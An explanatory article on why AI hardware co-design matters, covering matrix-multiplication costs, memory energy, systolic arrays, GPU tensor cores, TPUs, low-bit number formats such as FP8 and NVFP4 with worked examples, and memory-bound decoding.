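# Why hardware co-design matters for AI progress: accelerators, parallel machines and neuromorphic chips

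## What a neural network asks of a computer

In AI, hardware co-design means choosing the model, its software and its chip together, so that the limits of each shape the other two. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of rules written by a programmer. Running a network takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Training one, which means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good, takes far more. Over the past decade, companies have built processors called accelerators almost exclusively for this kind of arithmetic, and researchers have favoured networks that run well on them.

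It is hard to tell how much of AI's progress is due to this fit. In the same years, companies spent far more on computing, factories made better chips and researchers found better algorithms, and each of these would have brought some progress without co-design.

### A layer is mostly a matrix multiplication

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. To produce each of its outputs, a layer multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products. A layer with two input numbers and two outputs therefore has four weights. Suppose they are 2 and 1 for the first output and 3 and 4 for the second, and that the layer has two examples to process:

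| | Example A: 5 and 6 | Example B: 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First output (weights 2, 1) | 2×5 + 1×6 = 16 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |
| Second output (weights 3, 4) | 3×5 + 4×6 = 39 | 3×1 + 4×2 = 11 |

The grid of weights is a matrix, the examples side by side form a second matrix, and the calculation in the table is a matrix multiplication. Real layers differ mainly in size, with thousands of inputs and outputs. Between layers, the network applies a simple function to every number, such as setting negative values to zero. This step adds very little computation, but without it a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

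For each example, every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so running a network takes about 2 FLOP per weight. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues applied this count to the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and estimated that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token.

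*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind researchers, derives the factor of 6. Training first runs the network forwards, at 2 FLOP per weight for each token. It then measures the error and works backwards through the layers, with two more matrix multiplications of the same size at each layer. One gives the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP per weight, for a total of 6. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the rule to estimate that its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 140 billion FLOP.

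The rule ignores part of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the text. That comparison multiplies the tokens' own numbers by each other rather than by weights, and the arithmetic it requires per token grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that in a model about 8,000 numbers wide, attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic only at around 64,000 tokens. The rule therefore works for ordinary texts but undercounts for very long ones. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6, with an extra term for attention.

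Few other calculations reuse their data as heavily as matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016, *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*). For n = 1,000, that is 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or more than 600 operations per number. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, this is a large part of why researchers use networks dominated by matrix multiplication, because the bigger these networks get, the easier it is to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy.

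### Moving a number costs more than multiplying it

An ordinary computer makes poor use of that property because of a design that dates back to 1945. In June of that year, John von Neumann's draft report on the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, described a machine with one large memory for both instructions and data. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 30th* quotes the historian Brian Randell, who calls the report the first documented discussion of the idea's advantages. Most computers since have used the same design. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, fetches the numbers it needs, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. When the link to memory cannot keep up, the arithmetic units sit idle, a problem engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck.

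This traffic also uses energy. Horowitz (2014), in the keynote *Computing's Energy Problem*, gave figures for this energy use that chip designers still quote. The table below gives his figures as they appear in John Hennessy's Stanford slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). It also gives newer figures from Google's chip designers, which Taylor reproduces in *Importance of Co-Design*. SRAM is small, fast memory on the processor itself, DRAM is the much larger main memory on separate chips, and HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is stacked DRAM right beside the processor. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

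| Operation | Energy at 45 nm (picojoules) | Energy at 7 nm (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Read from a small SRAM | 10 | 7.5 |
| Read from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 (ordinary DRAM); 250–450 (HBM) |

The first column describes the 45-nanometre manufacturing process of the late 2000s. A DRAM read at that time delivered 64 bits, enough for two 32-bit numbers, so fetching one number took roughly 180 to 350 times as much energy as multiplying by it. Everything in the table except ordinary DRAM now takes less energy, but the gains are uneven. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, summarises the Google figures as an average improvement of 2.6 times between the two processes, with only 1.3 to 2.4 times for SRAM. A read from HBM takes less energy than one from ordinary DRAM, but still uses 190 to 340 times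 as much as a 32-bit multiplication.

A chip can reduce the energy it spends on memory access by reusing the data it fetches. If it fetches a weight from DRAM, uses it once and discards it, nearly all the energy goes into the fetch. If it uses the weight on a thousand tokens before discarding it, the fetch takes less energy per use than the multiplication does. Pedram and colleagues calculate that on-chip memory has to serve more than 99% of all memory requests before DRAM stops dominating the energy that memory uses. The roofline model, a standard chart in chip design, shows how the same trade-off limits speed.

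A CPU, the general-purpose processor at the centre of every computer, also wastes energy on the overhead of each instruction. According to Hennessy's slides, control work such as decoding and scheduling uses 20 to 40 picojoules per instruction in a modern CPU, and one access to the registers, the tiny memories that hold the numbers in current use, uses 6. A 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7, so the arithmetic accounts for around a tenth of the total, even when the data is already in the registers.

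That control machinery exists because ordinary programs are unpredictable. About a quarter of the instructions in a typical program are branches, points where the next step depends on a result, according to *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019). To stay busy, a CPU guesses which way each branch will go and starts work on up to 60 instructions in advance. When a guess is wrong, it discards that work. An Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions this way across a set of standard test programs. A matrix multiplication requires almost no guessing, since the whole sequence of steps is fixed before it starts. In an Intel CPU core analyzed in Hennessy's lecture slides, control circuits take up 30% of the silicon and arithmetic 21%. In the second generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator for neural networks, the shares are 2% and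 39%.

### Why general-purpose processors stalled

Waste of this kind mattered less while every new CPU was much faster than the last. Two trends, Moore's law and Dennard scaling, made that possible. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. In 1974 Robert Dennard showed that if engineers lowered the voltage in step with the size of the transistors, a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without running hotter.

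When every length on a chip shrinks to 0.7 of what it was, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of what it was, the energy of each switch falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34. Total power, the product of 2, 1.4 and 0.34, is then almost unchanged. But in the 2000s the voltage stopped falling, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Since then, as Pedram and colleagues explain, the energy per switch has fallen at best in proportion to length, to 0.7. Doubling the transistors now raises power by about 40% even if the clock runs no faster.

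Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson say it slowed sharply in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. They are probably describing different points in the same decline. As scaling declined, power replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and designers had to idle or slow parts of their chips to avoid overheating.

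This slowed the improvement of CPUs. In the 1980s and 1990s, the speed of a single processor on a standard set of programs grew by as much as 52% a year. Hennessy and Patterson showed in their 2018 lecture that this rate had since fallen to 23%, then 12%, and then about 3%. Doubling performance takes less than two years at 52% annual growth and more than twenty at 3%.

Manufacturers first responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. How much that helps depends on the program, and Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to happen one step after another, then n cores speed up the whole by at most

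1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1% of the work is sequential, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 39 with 64 cores and a limit of 100 however many cores are added. Hennessy and Patterson, who give a somewhat lower figure of about 35 for 64 cores, add that all the cores draw power throughout, so nearly half the energy is wasted.

Neural networks suit parallel hardware much better than most software does. In the small example above, all four results could be computed at once, and a real layer has millions of such independent sums. The layers must run in order, so Amdahl's law still limits the speedup. But each layer has enough work to keep a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units busy, and these units can share one stream of instructions, so each calculation needs less control overhead than on a CPU. The chip can also use numbers with fewer bits, since neural networks often need less precision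 than scientific software does.

Designers have pursued this in several kinds of chip:

- A CPU runs any program at all, and is at its best with varied, unpredictable work.
- A GPU (graphics processing unit), which began as a device for drawing images, applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. Patel and Singh report that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators.
- A custom accelerator such as Google's TPU gives up most of that flexibility for large blocks of multiply-and-add units, often in a grid that engineers call a systolic array.
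- An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has circuits that its owner can reconfigure after manufacture, and Microsoft has used such chips for neural networks in its data centres.
- A neuromorphic chip imitates the brain by keeping memory next to each processing element, and usually communicates in brief signals, or spikes. Patel and Singh judge these not yet ready for production use with the largest models.

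### Where co-design differs from faster chips

A specialised chip does not save much energy if nothing else changes. Pedram and colleagues make this point by applying Amdahl's law to energy. Accelerators can cut the energy of some computations by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but in a typical computer the memory system draws more than half the power. Even an accelerator that used no energy would therefore save less than half of the total. Getting the large gains requires rewriting the algorithm so that it rarely accesses main memory.

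For example, a programmer can rewrite matrix multiplication to access DRAM far less often. The simplest method computes the result row by row and rereads the whole second matrix for each row, which takes about n³ DRAM reads for n × n matrices. The programmer can instead split the matrices into b × b blocks that fit in on-chip memory (SRAM), and finish all the work on one block before fetching the next. This takes about 2n³/b + 2n² accesses. For n = 1,000 and b = 100, the count drops from about a billion to 22 million, with the same arithmetic. The best block size depends on how much SRAM the chip has, and chip designers need to know how programs will use SRAM to decide how much is worth building.

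Software alone can make a program run much faster on the same chip. Hennessy and Patterson describe an experiment in which programmers tuned a matrix multiplication for an Intel processor, starting from a version in Python, a convenient but slow language. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster. Running it on many cores, arranging the data to suit the on-chip memory and using instructions that handle 16 numbers at once brought the total speed-up to more than 62,000 times. They concede that this exaggerates the usual gap, since most people would use a ready-made library. Still, the same chip can be thousands of times slower or faster depending on the program, so a speed-up on new hardware may not be due to the hardware alone.

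Co-design in the full sense produces gains that require changes to both the chip and the model. Buying a faster chip to run the same model, or tuning a program for an existing chip, can also bring large gains, but neither is co-design because each changes only one side. Precision, the number of bits that store each number, is the clearest example of a gain that needs both. According to Taylor's figures, a 32-bit multiplication at 7 nm takes 1.31 picojoules, nearly 19 times the 0.07 picojoules of an 8-bit one. Getting that saving requires a chip with 8-bit multipliers and a model that stays accurate at 8 bits. On a chip that only multiplies at 32 bits, such a model still takes up less memory but saves no energy on arithmetic.

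Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI+HW 2035* that AI methods change within months, while hardware takes years. This makes co-design hard to arrange, because chip designers have to guess at models that do not exist yet and researchers build for the chips they already have. The thirty researchers, from universities and from companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, consider systematic co-design still far from mainstream. Google's TPU group is one of the exceptions. By Jouppi's account, it designed everything for its second chip together, from the compiler (the program that translates a model into the chip's instructions) to the physical layout of the circuits. Hennessy and Patterson thought large gains would require teams like this, in which people who understand the application, the compiler, the architecture and the manufacturing technology work on one design.

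## Matrix multiplication units and short number formats

Most of an accelerator's arithmetic speed comes from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and from number formats of only 16, 8 or 4 bits. Any network with large matrices can use these circuits, but to use the short formats, researchers have to change how they train the model.

### Inside a systolic array

A systolic array is a grid of cells. Each cell holds one weight and can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Inputs move across the grid from left to right, one cell per cycle, while partial sums move down. Researchers first proposed such arrays in the 1970s, and Jouppi recalls that mainstream computer designers had largely forgotten them by the time Google began work on the TPU.

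The small layer from the previous section fits on a 2-by-2 array. The top row takes each example's first number and holds the weights 2 and 3. The bottom row takes the second number and holds the weights 1 and 4. The left column produces the first output and the right column the second. Example A is 5 and 6, and example B is 1 and 2. Each example's second number enters one cycle after its first, so it arrives together with the partial sum from the cell above. Bold marks a finished output.

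| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 5×2 = 10 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | B: 1×2 = 2 | A: 5×3 = 15 | A: 10 + 6×1 = **16** | idle |
| 3 | idle | B: 1×3 = 3 | B: 2 + 2×1 = **4** | A: 15 + 6×4 = **39** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | B: 3 + 2×4 = **11** |

This takes eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory each time would make 16 reads. The array makes eight reads, one for each weight and one for each input, because every cell passes its input directly to the next cell. It also never sends a partial sum back to memory.

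The saving in reads grows with the size of the array. To process B examples, an n-by-n array reads n² weights and nB inputs, compared with 2n²B reads for the simple method. When n and B are both 256, that is about 131,000 reads instead of 33.6 million, or 256 times fewer. According to Jouppi's slides, each fetched number is used more than 100 times in practice, and the energy overhead per calculation is less than a tenth as large.

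Cells sit idle while the array fills and empties, as in cycles 1 and 4 above. A batch of B examples takes B + 2n − 2 cycles to pass through an n-wide array, so 8 examples on a 256-wide array would take 518 cycles, and each cell would work in only 8 of them. According to the chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in *How To Scale Your Model*, the chip avoids most of this waste by feeding in the next weights and inputs right behind the previous ones, so the delay occurs only once, at the start of a long calculation.

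A poor fit between the matrix and the array is harder to avoid. If a matrix is narrower than the array, the compiler fills the gap with padding, and some cells spend time multiplying the padding. The first TPU had an array 256 cells wide. Google then used 128-wide arrays until the sixth generation, when it returned to 256. According to *Matrix Multiply Unit*, an explainer from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a model whose heads (parallel sub-units of attention) are 128 numbers wide can use at most half of a 256-wide array during the attention step, and one whose heads are 64 wide can use at most a quarter. Model designers therefore have a reason to choose sizes that are multiples of the array's width.

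### Threads and tensor cores

A GPU gets its parallelism from threads, which are separate sequences of instructions that each work on their own data. It runs them in groups of 32 that normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. If the threads in a group take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another, and part of the group waits.

The engineer Charles Frye estimated in a 2025 talk, summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, that an Nvidia H100 can hold roughly 250,000 threads at once. Only some of them advance in any given cycle, but holding the rest lets the chip switch to a group that is ready when another has to wait for data. A GPU can make this switch every cycle, while a CPU takes roughly 1,000 cycles to switch threads.

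Threads hide waiting time, but each multiplication still needs an instruction and several register reads. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores to its GPUs, which multiply two small blocks of numbers in a single step. The first tensor cores handled 4-by-4 blocks, which takes 64 multiplications on 32 input numbers, so each number is used in four multiplications each time it is read.

Later tensor cores process larger blocks. When two matrices are too long for one step, the tensor core multiplies them in pieces along their length and adds up the results. Nvidia doubled the length of each piece in its current GPU, Rubin, so a multiplication that took four steps on the previous one, Blackwell, takes two.

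GPUs and TPUs have become more alike as a result. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a collection of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory, and that description also fits a TPU. They still differ mainly in how they divide the work. Rubin has 896 tensor cores across 224 processors, whereas a TPU has a handful of large arrays. Small units waste less computation on awkwardly shaped matrices, while large arrays reuse each number more often and need less control circuitry.

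### What the first TPU achieved

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) is the best-documented test of a systolic array against ordinary processors, and one of the oldest. It describes the TPU, a chip that Google had been using since 2015. In 2013, Google had projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run its speech-recognition networks. Its engineers designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

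The chip could run finished networks but not train them. It had a 256-by-256 array of 8-bit multipliers, which at 700 million cycles per second gave a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. Google compared it with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres. The test used six networks that represented 95% of the company's inference work:

- two multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers like the one in the example
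- two LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time
- two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition

| Result, relative to the CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, range over the six networks | 0.3–2.7 | 1.2–71 |
| Speed, geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Speed, average weighted by actual use | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 1.2–2.1 | 17–34 |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU | 1.7–2.9 | 41–83 |

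The TPU was about 13 to 15 times as fast as the GPU, and its server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt. The array accounts for only part of these gains, because the test also measured the effect of the TPU's shorter number format. Reading notes on Alastair Reid's website, *In-datacenter performance analysis of a tensor processing unit*, point out that the CPU and GPU worked with 32-bit numbers while the TPU used 8 or 16 bits.

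The TPU also lost less speed when answers had to arrive quickly. For one application, Google required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs are most efficient on large batches, which take longer to collect and process. Under the time limit, the CPU reached 42% of its top speed, the GPU 37% and the TPU 80%.

Even so, the array was idle most of the time. On average the six networks ran at 21 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of the peak, mainly because four of them were waiting for weights from memory. On one of the LSTMs the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

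A bigger array would have performed slightly worse. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a 600-by-600 matrix, which a 256-wide array covers in nine steps, taking a total of 18 microseconds. A 512-wide array needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds.

### Range and precision

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set a power of two, and the mantissa bits hold the binary digits that follow a leading 1. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². More exponent bits extend the range of numbers the format can represent, and more mantissa bits reduce the gap between neighbouring numbers.

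| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Neural networks generally tolerate low precision better than a narrow range. The 16-bit format FP16 is more precise than BF16, but very small gradients fall below FP16's range and become zero. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with half the bits.

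By Jouppi's account, BF16 began in software, where Google's programs saved storage by keeping only the first 16 bits of each FP32 number. The designers of the second TPU realised that they could multiply these shortened numbers in hardware, add the products in FP32 and get the same results as the existing software. This saved a lot of circuitry, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. Researchers could also move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs without retuning it.

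### Why 4-bit numbers share a scale

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most real weights are far smaller than 0.5, so nearly all would round to zero. The solution is to divide a block of weights by a common scale factor that brings the largest to 6, and to store that factor alongside the block.

Suppose a block holds the weights 0.30, 0.24, −0.11 and 0.01. The scale factor is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05.

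| Weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest FP4 value | Value after rescaling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| −0.11 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The absolute errors add up to 0.06, about 9% of the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weight 0.24 has the largest error because FP4 has no value between 4 and 6.

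One very large value can make the other values in its block inaccurate. If the first weight were 3.0 instead of 0.30, the scale would be 0.5, and both −0.11 and 0.01 would round to zero. Language models produce many such outliers. Patel and Singh report that in models above about 6.7 billion weights, some of the numbers passing between layers are around a hundred times larger than typical ones. Smaller blocks limit the loss of accuracy because each outlier affects fewer values.

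Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two versions of this scheme, both of which Nvidia's chips support. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's own NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale. That scale is an FP8 number, so it can fit the block more closely, and a further FP32 factor adjusts the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

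The finer scale reduces the error even in the example above. MXFP4 would have to round the scale of 0.05 up to the next power of two, 0.0625. The largest weight would then decode to 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the total error would rise from 0.06 to 0.085.

### What current chips offer

Blackwell's tensor cores have circuits that read the 4-bit numbers and their scales directly, multiply the blocks, apply the scales and add up the results in FP32.

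Nvidia lists Rubin, which is now on sale, at 35 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4, 17.5 in FP8 and 4 in BF16. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second. By these figures, Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, although they are only half as long. This suggests that Nvidia gave the short formats a disproportionate share of the chip.

A chip's speed depends on the type of number format as well as its length. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives a rate of only 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, the format the first TPU was built around. A model prepared for 8-bit integers would have one-seventieth the peak speed on Rubin of one prepared for FP8, which is also 8 bits long.

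Google's eighth-generation TPU comes as two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give peak FP4 speeds of 12.6 petaFLOP/s for the 8t and 10.1 petaFLOP/s for the 8i, and say that built-in FP4 support doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units.

These peak figures are a poor guide to value for money. In SemiAnalysis's inference tests, Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, was slower than Nvidia's GPUs at most settings, but its lower hourly cost made up for much of the difference.

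### Training in 8 bits

Engineers can run a finished model in a short format by rounding its weights once. Training is harder because it makes many tiny changes to the weights, and each step builds on the errors of the last. Suppose a weight of 1 should grow by 0.001. The next BF16 number after 1 is 1.0078, so the result rounds back to 1, and the weight would still be 1 after a thousand such updates. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and use the short format only for the matrix multiplications.

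This is not always enough. Training of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Swiss universities, switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Each GPU's speed rose from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second, a gain of 26%. Those speeds are possible only for the smaller of the model's two versions, which has 8 billion weights rather than 70 billion. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, immediately rose by about 0.01 and then held steady. After another 300 billion tokens it rose much further, and the developers abandoned FP8 for the main run.

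In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, some of the same researchers (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) then changed the model by rearranging the steps that keep the numbers between layers at a similar size. This removed most of the large outliers, so every matrix multiplication inside the transformer's layers could run in FP8. The finished models did as well on standard tasks as those trained in BF16.

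Other teams have successfully trained models in FP8 using different methods. In *μnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adjusted how the model scales its numbers and trained models of 1 to 13 billion weights up to 33% faster with no loss of quality. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that its method cut training time by 7% to 22% for models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

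All these gains are well below the doubling or more in peak speed that FP8 offers. Amdahl's law limits them because the rest of the training step runs no faster, and converting numbers to FP8 also takes time.

### Training in 4 bits

The longest early test of FP4 was the one in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. They needed four measures to keep the 4-bit run on course:

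- They kept about 16% of the model's linear layers, mostly near the end, in BF16. Training failed when every such layer used FP4.
- They rounded gradients at random, with probabilities that depend on distance. Ordinary rounding always turns 0.2 into 0. Random rounding turns it into 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.2 and the errors tend to cancel out.
- They gave weights square blocks of 16 by 16. Training uses each weight matrix by rows on the way forwards and by columns on the way back. With blocks that run along a single row, the two directions would round the same weight differently, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different network.
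- They spread out outliers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of them. It turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, for example, which FP4 can store much more easily. The transform cancels out if both matrices in a multiplication go through it.

When the researchers dropped any one of these measures partway through the run, the loss got worse. With all four, the loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model was about three points behind on coding tasks, a gap the researchers suspect may be noise.

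In a second experiment from the same report, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in each format. Compared with BF16, its loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. Although the gap between the two was only one percentage point, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more training to close it.

Later work has narrowed the gap to BF16. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% above it for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, of which each token uses about 3 billion. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) had reported a gap of 2.4% (a loss of 2.55 against 2.49) for a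 much smaller model trained on a tenth as many tokens.

Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the network in BF16 in both of their main runs. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model into FP4, training broke down after more than 300 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short trial can point to the wrong recipe.

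*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) is a partial counterexample. Its developers trained the 4-billion-weight model, including its first and last layers, in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, then finished in BF16. The model may have stayed stable because it is smaller and has an unusual design that normalises its internal numbers.

Training Dory in NVFP4 was only about 20% faster than in BF16, although Blackwell's peak rate is four to six times higher in FP4. If closing a 1% loss gap takes anything like the 36% extra training in Nvidia's experiment, a 20% speed-up would not make up for it. Dory's developers finished training in BF16, which removes much of the gap. Larger models should also gain more speed from FP4, because they spend more of their time on matrix multiplication.

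### Skipping half the numbers

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and a chip could save work by skipping them. But if they are scattered at random, finding the remaining weights takes about as much work as skipping saves. Nvidia's 2:4 sparsity solves this by requiring at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The chip stores only the other two and their positions, and does half as many multiplications. For example, 0.1, −0.9, 0.05 and 0.7 would become 0, −0.9, 0 and 0.7, and the chip would store only −0.9 and 0.7 with their positions.

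The chip provides the circuits for sparsity, but developers have to find a model that still works with half its numbers missing. Rubin's headline figure of 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 relies on sparsity, and the figure is 35 when the chip does every multiplication. Rubin can also apply the sparsity pattern to attention scores as it calculates them, without changing the weights. Nvidia calls this method safe but gives no accuracy figures to support the claim.

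### Below four bits

*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026), concludes that most of the easy gains from shorter formats are gone, since common formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits, with "little or no room to shrink further".

The evidence supports this for training. Even at 4 bits, most recipes depend on keeping some layers in a longer format. Further cuts would also save less than they seem to. A 2-bit number has only four possible values. With one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, it would take up 2.5 bits, so it would save 44% over NVFP4 instead of half.

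Weights can be stored in fewer bits than the chip uses to multiply them. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses a trained model's weights to 3 or 4 bits each with very little loss of accuracy. The chip expands the weights again before multiplying, so GPTQ reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic.

Ternary models use even shorter weights, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, which is about 1.6 bits of information. Microsoft researchers trained one with about 2 billion weights, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, on 4 trillion tokens, and reported in 2025 that it performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. Multiplying a number by a ternary weight only requires adding, subtracting or skipping that number, so a chip designed for ternary models would barely need multipliers. But the published specifications for Rubin and the TPU 8 chips list no format below 4 bits. A company that wanted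 ternary circuits would have to commit to them years in advance, before anyone had shown that ternary weights are enough for the largest models.

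## Memory as the bottleneck

Shorter number formats and larger multiplication units raise a chip's peak speed, but the chip reaches that peak only if its memory delivers numbers fast enough. Memory is often too slow for language models, especially when a trained model is generating an answer.

### The roofline model

The roofline model gives an upper limit on how fast a calculation can run on a particular chip:

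attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs per byte moved. On a chart, the limit on the calculation's speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then flattens at the chip's peak speed, like the outline of a roof.

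Google's TPU 8i has a peak of 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, an HBM bandwidth of 8,601 GB/s. At these rates, it can do about 1,170 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. A calculation that does fewer FLOP per byte is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, while one that does more is compute-bound.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations. If each number is stored in 4 bits, the two matrices and the result take up 1.5 MB, so the intensity is about 1,330 operations per byte, just enough to keep the TPU 8i busy. Adding the same matrices takes only a million operations for the same 1.5 MB, so the intensity drops to 0.67 and the chip runs at less than 0.1% of its peak.

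This threshold rises whenever designers increase arithmetic throughput faster than memory bandwidth. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs must perform 1,250 FLOP per byte to use its full arithmetic throughput at 4-bit precision. The newer GB300 rack has 50% more throughput and the same bandwidth, so it must perform 1,875. A calculation that performs 1,000 FLOP per byte would run no faster on the newer rack, because bandwidth limits it on both.

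### Prefill and decode

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A model with 70 billion weights stored in 4 bits each takes up 35 GB. Each token takes 2 FLOP per weight, and each weight is half a byte, so processing a single token takes 4 FLOP per byte fetched. During prefill, a prompt of 8,000 tokens uses each fetched weight 8,000 times, which raises the ratio to 32,000 FLOP per byte, far above the threshold. A TPU 8i at peak speed would finish the prefill in about 0.11 seconds.

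During decode, the chip has to fetch all 35 GB again for every token. At 8,601 GB/s this takes 4.1 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes at least 4.1 seconds, or 37 times as long as processing the 8,000-token prompt.

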